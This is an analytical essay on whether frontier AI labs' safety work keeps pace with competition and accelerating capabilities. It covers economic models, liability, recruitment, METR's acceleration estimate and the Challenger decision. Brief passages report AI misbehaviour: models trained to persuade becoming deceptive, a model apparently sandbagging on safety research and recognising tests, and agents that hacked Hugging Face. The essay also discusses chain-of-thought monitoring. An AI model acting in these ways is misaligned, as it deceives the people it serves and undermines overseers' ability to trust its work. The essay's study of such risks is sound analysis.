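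A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. With five firms whose products are fairly similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that for every dollar one firm gains by reducing its accident costs, the other four together lose about 57 cents. Each firm ignores the loss to its rivals, so if β is 1, it ends up with about 53 per cent more safety data than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The hope of taking sales from rivals makes firms spend more on safety in Tsoy's model, whereas the hope of taking a prize from rivals makes labs hurry in Gan's.

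Adding rivals can still lower safety, because each firm has smaller profits from which to recover the cost. With five such firms instead of two, each firm's safety data falls by about 17 per cent if the firms, rather than the provider, set the level of safety.

Frontier labs are in the provider's position, where the incentive for safety is weaker. In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing for accidents and profits from safety only by charging higher fees. If it charges subscriptions and has the same bargaining power as each firm, it keeps half of what its safety work is worth to the firms but pays the whole cost. If the usefulness of its safety data also grows with the square root of the amount, it collects a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry.

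The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more safety training, but each bargains with it separately, so it does less than they would want as a group. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, they make up the shortfall, and the final product is equally safe but costs more to produce. If they rely entirely on the provider, the product that reaches the public can be less safe. Strong competition between the firms can prevent this by raising what they will pay for a safer model.

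Tsoy's result covers errors such as toxic output, unqualified advice and help with misconduct, but explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful. The main model has only one provider, so it does not show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either of them safer.

Customers may also want things that reduce safety. Anthropic's customers complained about refusals before it cut its interventions on medical and biological questions. Some businesses also ask for zero data retention, which means the lab does not store what they send to the model and so has less data to search for misuse. Anthropic decided to drop zero data retention, then reversed the decision. Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, counts the original decision among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure.

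A customer who cannot detect a fault may even reward it. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent rise in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. Simulated audiences may be easier to fool than a company's purchasing department, but the experiment shows how models trained to win customers over can become less honest with them.

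### Harm to people who never bought the product

The travel agency has a reason to fix its chatbot because the person who gets bad advice is a customer who can complain, sue or leave. But if a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital may not be a customer of the lab, and the lab's customers may be satisfied. The lab then loses no money unless the attack damages its reputation or someone makes it pay for the harm.

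Liability can make it pay. In Tsoy's model, doubling the cost of accidents through fines raises the firms' safety level by about 41 per cent if β is 1, though it also reduces their profits. Amodei wants to keep the existing rule that a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and he does not want compliance with a new AI law to protect it from lawsuits. But he rejects the view that liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes these passages and agrees, because he thinks the incentives do not line up. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

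A hypothetical case shows one reason why they don't. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so a precaution that removes the danger for $30 billion is worth it for society. But the company can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and its owners would save money by skipping the precaution. If the possible damage were $10 million, the company would have to pay for all of it, and the same law would deter it properly.

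Insurance could give labs a financial reason to be careful before anything goes wrong, because insurers can charge careless labs higher annual premiums. This works best for moderate losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn which precautions prevent them. Insurers have no record of claims from AI catastrophes to learn from. They also have limited capital and cap what their policies pay, so the most extreme damage would remain uninsured.

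### Reputation and recruitment

Reputation can reward safety work that customers cannot inspect, but only if outsiders can tell careful labs from those that only sound careful. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or could check the new one. Written reports have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz values the labs' risk reports, which often contain embarrassing admissions, but he doubts that a law could specify a report that Meta or xAI could not easily game.

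According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and could cost it revenue. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless of the news.

Recruitment may be a stronger force, since a small number of researchers can greatly affect a lab and rivals compete hard for them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. Once a few have cited the same practice, he reports, those companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail".

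The mechanism is plausible because an employer that loses a candidate this way learns why and what it could change. But Amodei names neither a practice nor a company that changed course, so outsiders cannot check how often it works. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite a safety practice even if it didn't affect their decision, so the rival may overestimate how much recruits care. He thinks this mistake would usually do good, but a rival that discovered it would have less reason to keep the practice.

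Candidates also have other motives. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees were millionaires after its stock-market listing. A commentary quoted in White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* attributes OpenAI's loss of its lead partly to the "huge amounts of talent" that went to Anthropic. It argues that researchers at Anthropic can build a "machine god" and still see themselves as people who care about the dangers. If that is what attracts them, a lab needs both a reputation for safety and a place at the frontier to recruit them, so competition for staff also gives it a reason to race.

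Staff do not all move towards one lab. Alberto notes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Andrej Karpathy left OpenAI for Anthropic, while Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. When worried researchers gather at one company, the companies they leave lose people who would have argued for caution. Recruitment improves the industry only if those companies change enough to make up for that loss.

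### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei's theory combines these forces. A lab develops a safety technique and publishes it for others to use. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices, and its detailed accounts of the risks help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" and presents his strategy as a way to counteract it, not as an attempt to finish a safe system before a rival finishes an unsafe one.

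Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Meta published its framework in early 2025, and xAI released a draft around the same time. The timing fits Amodei's account, especially the three-month gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. But the British government had asked the labs for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Meta and xAI may have been keeping that promise more than reacting to the loss of recruits.

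The published frameworks gave staff and outsiders commitments to hold the labs to. However, each lab wrote its own rules and could change them, so copying another lab's framework raises the standard only to the extent that the copy is binding. Anthropic later removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it wrote a separate compliance document for California's AI law. Mowshowitz fears that labs will write one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real".

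Embedded evaluators are a more recent and better test, because a lab gives up more by admitting an outsider than by publishing a document. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, and OpenAI then did the same. According to Mowshowitz, both have let evaluators in, but neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the labs want to protect trade secrets. In this case copying changed what the labs did, though by less than they had announced.

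Good practices can also start at OpenAI, the lab that Anthropic's founders left. OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and so roughly indicate how fast a lab's pretraining is improving. Zarkesh describes such figures as some of the most closely guarded information in the industry and regards their release as an "olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that rivals would reciprocate. He acknowledges that OpenAI may prefer pacing based on this measure because it would suit its competitive position. Amodei gave the disclosure one sentence in his essay, which Zarkesh considered dismissive, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员*, a Chinese news report on Zarkesh's letter.

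*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) criticizes the company's plan at length but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. It is harder to tell whether this influence makes up for Anthropic speeding up the race.

### Whether a careful lab has to lead

Anthropic has long argued that safety research needs advanced models to work on. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that the company's researchers were already building deliberately deceptive models in 2023 to find out which training methods would remove the deception. A leading company also has more influence over others. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that Amodei has spoken of making Anthropic "the pre-eminent company" so that it can get the rest of the industry to follow. *Anthropic, and taking “technical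 philosophy” more seriously*, an outside summary of the strategy, describes the aim as keeping "a seat at the table" when governments make AI policy.

Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in this, because leading gives Anthropic more power to raise other labs' standards but "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a race to the top still works to some extent from behind. The case for leading can therefore rest only on the safety gains that Anthropic could not have made from second place. Amodei believes those gains are large, and he wrote in October that the forces behind the strategy are "hugely more effective" at the frontier. He has not published evidence showing how large the gains are.

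Gan's model illustrates how much a careful lab would have to achieve to justify joining the race. In the model, adding a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. If the newcomer then persuaded all three labs to devote five times as much of their computing to safety, the chance would fall to about 54 per cent, roughly what it was before the newcomer joined. Joining is easier to justify if a less careful company would otherwise have taken the newcomer's place. Anthropic makes a similar argument about slowing down, which it says could let "the least cautious actors" catch up.

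Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic comes out ahead. He joined the company in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. He still believes the founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

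Zarkesh traces the problem to that sincerity. People who believe their lab is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so they can justify compromises on safety that protect its position. He says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

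Zarkesh believes Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks it helped China through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. His letter doesn't estimate how much later these advances would have come without Anthropic. His view of the company's incentives is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on such an estimate. If Anthropic justifies its speed by saying that rivals can't be trusted, evidence that a rival has become more trustworthy weakens the case for Anthropic's own work. Its staff therefore have a reason to discount that evidence. Zarkesh says he did so himself and didn't see how far it went until he had left.

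This would also damage the race to the top, since a company can hardly lead by example once it has alienated the people it hopes to influence. It would make cooperation harder too. Every method of pacing has flaws and will favour some labs over others, so Zarkesh fears that Anthropic will always find a reasonable objection to a method that threatens its lead. Yet he credits the company with making real sacrifices, including delaying pretraining and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work, and he thinks it is now in an "extraordinary position" to do good.

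Amodei's main defence is that record. In his October reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, he listed choices that had lost Anthropic money or part of its lead. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they included backing California's AI law, strict filters on biological questions, holding back its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's own list included Anthropic's heavy spending on computing, its looser safety framework and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of these better. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but he suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic does not always put its lead first, but it covers only what Anthropic gave up, not whether rivals slowed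 down or became safer as a result.

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* offers another defence, which is that Anthropic would have done less harm by racing if language models are not the route to AGI. Its safety research might then be of little use, but faster progress in language models would not bring AGI much closer either. This covers only one way the research could fail. Language models might lead to AGI while the safety methods that work on today's models stop working on much stronger ones, and then the acceleration would do its full harm.

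A lead could still be valuable if the lab used it to stop and do safety work at the critical moment. CA23 believes that this is Anthropic's real plan, but expects its lead to be less than a month. Amodei has claimed that Anthropic had a lead of several months when it was holding back Mythos. In the earlier example of the fifty-person safety team, the repair took about a month, so a lab with a lead that short could fix one serious fault before its rivals caught up, but probably not two.

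In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether being able to build a dangerous technology more safely than others justifies building it, but argues that anyone who builds it for that reason takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Amodei can answer that he now asks Congress for speed limits that would bind Anthropic too. Anthropic's earlier draft bill was a less convincing answer, because it would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not consider it clearly better than passing no bill.

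## How much safety work the labs do, and whether it keeps pace

Besides the sacrifices Amodei lists, labs can point to the amount of safety work they do, which the word "nonstop" suggests is large. Anthropic and OpenAI have given some figures for the people, computing power and repairs involved, and these suggest that the work increased rapidly in the second half of 2026. Capabilities were also growing faster by then, so it is useful to compare how fast safety work and capabilities grew.

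### Staff, computing power and money

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety work in August 2026. By the end of November it had also moved dozens of technical employees and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Most of the dozens already moved came from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models). Their new projects cover alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

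If these groups do not overlap, the transfers total around 300 people, or about 6 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. That is a large change within a few months. But the figures leave out everyone who already worked on safety, so they don't show how much the safety teams grew in proportion to their earlier size. The new arrivals also can't all help equally soon, since a product engineer can fix insecure software almost immediately but may need months of learning before contributing to alignment research.

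The effect of moving people to safety work also depends on which team they leave. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) lists moving researchers from capabilities to safety among Anthropic's sacrifices. Someone who moves from pretraining adds to safety work and also slows the growth of the capabilities that safety work has to control, while someone who moves from a product team mostly slows the next product feature.

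OpenAI's figures are in different units. Brockman's statement that a quarter of its production engineers had moved to security gives a share but no headcount. Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, told MIT Technology Review in September that 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power had moved to safety. Many alignment experiments involve training or running large models, so researchers can't do them without enough chips. But "safety" could cover anything from those experiments to the classifiers that scan customers' requests, and spending on classifiers rises with sales even if concern about safety doesn't.

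OpenAI's record is a reason to ask for outside confirmation of such a figure. In July 2023 it promised a new team called Superalignment 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

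The wording of the pledge was also a weakness. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 and none of what it bought later. If the company's total grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4 per cent of the new total. Chen's figure is more credible than a promise because it describes a change that he says has already happened, but the public has only his word for it.

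None of these figures shows how much money the labs spend on safety. If each of the 300 people Anthropic moved cost $1 million a year, they would cost $300 million a year, or about 2 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This rough calculation suggests that Anthropic gives up less by paying their salaries than by losing the work they would otherwise have done on new models and products. Comparable recent figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are scarce, so a fair ranking of the labs by effort isn't possible.

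Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Amodei. That is a lot of work, but the count depends on how hard a company looks and what it calls an issue. Amodei said the scale was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. To judge the effect on risk, outsiders would need to know how many of these issues could have let someone steal a model, how many remain, and how quickly new ones appear. Claude writes most of the new code at Anthropic, so engineers have more code to check as well as better tools for checking it.

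### How fast capabilities are growing

METR spent eleven weeks examining whether progress inside Anthropic had sped up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It also saw scores for unreleased models and records of which employees had contributed to which advances, according to METR's explanation, quoted in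 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic considered the information too sensitive to share.

The main public evidence on the pace of AI progress is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the past year produced roughly as much progress as the two years before it.

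METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on the interviews, staff surveys and evidence it could not publish. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Different ways of analysing the index give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the benchmarks than its rivals do.

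The benchmarks may exaggerate the change because they favour tasks with easily checked answers. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But anyone looking only at released models would have underestimated the change. Mowshowitz notes that these models fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only with the newer internal models included.

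METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Safety staff would have time to catch up after a one-off improvement in training, but AI's help with research can grow with each new model. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

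Employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and individual productivity gains don't speed up the company by the same amount. If researchers do half the work on a project 12 times as fast but the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

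Even METR's more modest figure came sooner than some specialists had expected. In July a researcher at METR (2026) guessed that AI could double the overall speed of Anthropic's research and development within the next year or so. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The comparison is loose because METR's November estimate includes causes other than AI, but progress was clearly faster than they had expected.

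The public cannot check the most important part of METR's case, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the cuts made the study harder to check but feared that publishing the details would give rivals "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

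His explanation is reasonable, but it means competition also hides the evidence needed to judge whether safety work is keeping up. A doubling is the best available estimate for Anthropic, with a real chance that the true figure is much lower or higher. The estimate doesn't extend to other labs, since METR studied only Anthropic.

### What faster progress does to the same safety team

If a lab has 200 people working on safety and produces a new generation of models every six months, it can put 100 person-years of safety work into each generation. If a generation takes three months instead, it can put in only 50. Everyone would have to work twice the hours to get back to 100, which would exhaust the team and leave it no better prepared than before.

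A lab could also keep its six-month schedule and make each generation twice as large an advance. The same 100 person-years would then have to cover twice as much progress, which comes to the same thing. The range that METR considers plausible, along with its estimate from all developers' models, gives these results:

| Speed of progress compared with before | Time for what used to be six months' progress | Safety work by 200 people in that time |
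|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 6 months | 100 person-years |
| 1.3 | 4.6 months | 77 person-years |
| 1.4 | 4.3 months | 71 person-years |
| 2 | 3 months | 50 person-years |
| 3 | 2 months | 33 person-years |

Longer hours can make up little of the shortfall at labs where many researchers already work to their limits. More staff would help, but with progress twice as fast, the lab in the example would need 400 people to put 100 person-years into each generation. Anthropic's transfer of around 300 people would have doubled its safety staff only if no more than about 300 people already worked on safety. If the pace of progress doubled again, the staff would have to double again, and the supply of experienced safety researchers cannot grow that fast for long.

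Extra time helps in the same way. A six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November gives 200 people about 23 more person-years of working time. It also leaves room for tests that take weeks to run, which extra staff cannot always shorten.

Real models do not arrive on such a regular schedule. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Gaps of a month or two leave a team very little time to learn from one model's faults before the next one appears. However, the three models may not be full generations, and later models in a series can reuse many of the tests and safeguards developed for earlier ones.

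In the example, each step in capability needs a fixed amount of safety work. In practice, the amount could fall as staff build better tools, or rise because a more capable model can do more kinds of damage and may be harder to test. Nobody has a good measure of how much safety work is enough, so it is hard to support a claim that the labs are keeping up or that they are behind by a particular amount.

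### Problems that more staff may not solve

Extra staff help most with problems that people already know how to solve. An engineer who finds a security fault usually knows how to fix it and can check whether the fix worked. Nobody has a comparably reliable way to confirm that a model has the goals its developers intended, especially if the model is more capable than the people testing it. Because such a method has yet to be discovered, a lab can't estimate how long the work will take, as it could with a list of repairs.

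This is the main point on which Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small through good choices about training, safeguards and pace. Mowshowitz calls this a theory of "operational excellence". He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but thinks that much more capable systems will pose problems that Anthropic's methods can't solve. If he is right, moving another 300 people to the same kinds of work would do little to reduce the largest risk.

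Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The objection is strong, because a promise to stop protects people only if the lab can recognize in time that it should stop. But the objection does not show that safety methods will fail, and methods that work on today's models at least give researchers something to build on.

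The overlap between safety work and product improvement also makes progress on safety hard to measure. *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capabilities. A lab could therefore report progress on safety when it had mainly built a more capable model. Headcounts have a similar problem, because a person on a "safety" team may be doing work the company would have wanted anyway.

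Anthropic's changes in 2026 show how hard it is to separate safety work from commercial work. It built restricted computing clusters that make its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, harder to steal. This reduces the danger of a criminal or a hostile state running the model without safeguards. It also protects an asset worth billions, and Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more research into such clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. Similarly, improving the tasks used in reinforcement learning can make a model both better aligned and more useful to customers.

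Such work is weak evidence that engineers' concern offsets competition, and it can even lead a lab to release a model sooner. If engineers build a classifier accurate enough to block cyberattacks without annoying customers, executives have one less reason to hold back a powerful model.

Measures that require a company to sacrifice something are better evidence. Anthropic says it now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety and "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, before using them in training. This policy could force it to give up a technique that makes models more capable but harder to monitor. The policy will be tested most when an assessment goes against a technique that a rival is already using.

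Labs can also do more testing and still learn too little. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, running the test more often reveals little about what else it can do. Repeating tests also helps little if the model can recognize them, as Astra often did.

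In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

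The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters when a lab ties safeguards to a threshold. The lab has to decide whether the threshold has been met, and competition gives it a reason to choose the more convenient answer when the evidence is unclear. More staff can collect more data, but someone still has to decide in advance what the lab will do if the result is uncertain.

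A lab's safety conclusion can also go further than its tests justify. In February, Anthropic argued in a report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support this conclusion. The risk may well have been low anyway. More tests would have strengthened the report only if they provided the missing support.

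### Using AI to do safety research

The person-years calculation leaves out the most hopeful possibility, that AI could also speed up safety research. If AI makes safety researchers twice as productive, 200 of them can do in three months what used to take six, so the safety work done on each generation of models stays the same even if generations arrive twice as fast. The outcome depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up work on capabilities.

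Safety work may keep pace in security. A program can search code for vulnerabilities, and engineers can check whether each one is real. Claude is also helping Anthropic replace outside software with more secure versions built in-house. These tasks resemble the well-specified ones on which METR found rapid AI progress, and AI could let a fairly small team make thousands of repairs.

Alignment research is often less well specified than capabilities research. A researcher making a model faster can measure its speed, but one studying whether a model hides its intentions may not know what a correct answer would look like. An AI assistant can still write code, run experiments and suggest explanations, but it is less clear that it can decide which experiment would settle the question. Anthropic told METR that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions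 still played a smaller role.

In August 2026, Anthropic published work on automated researchers, which are meant to do more than assist human ones. They are attractive because a lab can run many copies of a model at once, while good human researchers are scarce. But results on problems that a lab has chosen and can score do not show that its models could handle the parts of alignment that nobody knows how to score.

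The time people need to check AI work can limit how much AI speeds up safety research. Suppose an AI system completes a study in an hour that would take a person two weeks, but a person needs one week to verify it. The researcher can complete only twice as many studies as before, however fast the AI works. Skipping the checks would remove the limit, but the lab would be relying on the model to evaluate methods meant to control that model or its successors.

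*AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a finding from November that makes those checks look more important: GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. The model may lack the necessary skill, in which case the poor results will be visible and better training may fix the problem. Or it may be able to do the work but hold back. A more capable model might hold back more convincingly, and researchers could discard a good safety method because the AI had tested it badly.

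The finding about Astra undermines the assumption that a model that excels at capabilities research will be equally helpful with safety. It does not refute Anthropic's work, since another company's model may behave differently on other tasks. Until researchers can show that the assumption holds, the cautious estimate is that AI will speed up security work a great deal and alignment research much less.

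Anthropic plans to try giving safety research a head start. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, staff will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. They may use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. If new models arrive two months apart, safety researchers will have exclusive use of the latest one for up to about a quarter of the time. Amodei has said that Anthropic could extend the 14-day period. The benefit to safety research depends on how soon the company clears the model and on whether the model does that research as well as it can.

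## What worried employees can change inside a company

More safety staff, chips and tests lower the risk from a model only if somebody acts on the results. To delay a release, a worried engineer has to notice a problem, report it, persuade others that it is real and get it to someone with the authority to postpone the release. Suppose each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Only about 41 per cent of real problems would then cause a delay. Greater concern mostly improves noticing and reporting, and raising the success rate of both to 95 per cent would increase the total to only about 58 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a company full of worried people can still release an unsafe model.

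### Where a warning can get lost

Engineers can notice more when they can see more of a model's behaviour. Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, in a record called a chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers used these records to investigate how hundreds of its agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. If a lab switched to a design that reasons with fewer written steps, its engineers could have much less to report, even if they were just as worried.

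Employees who report concerns can lose money. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and he risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Shares also give current staff a reason to keep quiet. Someone who holds $2 million of stock loses $200,000 if a public warning lowers the share price by 10 per cent. A scandal would also cost that person money, so owning shares can give employees a reason to fix a fault quietly, but rarely a reason to tell the public about it.

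Managers control the release schedule and decide who examines the models. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from head of preparedness, the team that tracked catastrophic risks, to a job focused on AI reasoning, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The company said he would still do core safety work. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reports that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026. A reorganization can remove the person an engineer would normally have warned, though neither change proves that OpenAI wanted fewer warnings. Executives also face pressure from investors. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, although another found the company's warnings credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

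Worried people also leave. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months up to August 2024. If 30 of a lab's 100 researchers are worried and 15 of them leave, the worried share falls from 30 to 18 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

Worried employees can find good reasons to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Staying may well be right for an alignment researcher, since a lab that will keep building anyway is safer with one than without. But this argument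 holds at any level of danger, as long as others would keep building. Anyone who accepts it therefore needs another way to decide when to stop, and Zarkesh's admission that he discounted unwelcome evidence while at Anthropic suggests how hard that is from inside a lab.

### The night before the Challenger launch

In January 1986, engineers noticed a danger to the space shuttle Challenger, reported it and persuaded their own vice president within a few hours, but the shuttle still took off the next morning.

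The engineers worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster against hot gas. On the coldest earlier launch, with the rings at about 53°F (12°C), a good deal of soot had got past a seal. The forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). The engineer Roger Boisjoly later told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that sealing a joint with a cold, hard ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told NASA on a conference call that the company advised against launching below 53°F.

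NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said the advice appalled him, but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the new data did not change NASA's existing reasons for flying. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the advice without polling the engineers.

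Lund explained that he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove that the booster would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. The engineers' case did have gaps, because Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, he had been seeking better data on the rings since October, and a launch at 75°F had also let soot through. An ordinary flight review required the contractor to show that the rocket was ready, so such gaps would have been a reason to wait, but that evening the managers treated them as a reason to fly. The statistician Edward Tufte thinks a full display of the O-ring record would probably have changed the decision, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, but it is unclear how much of that record anyone had assembled by then.

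Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, chose not to pass the warning to the next level of NASA, so the officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it or that its engineers still opposed it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

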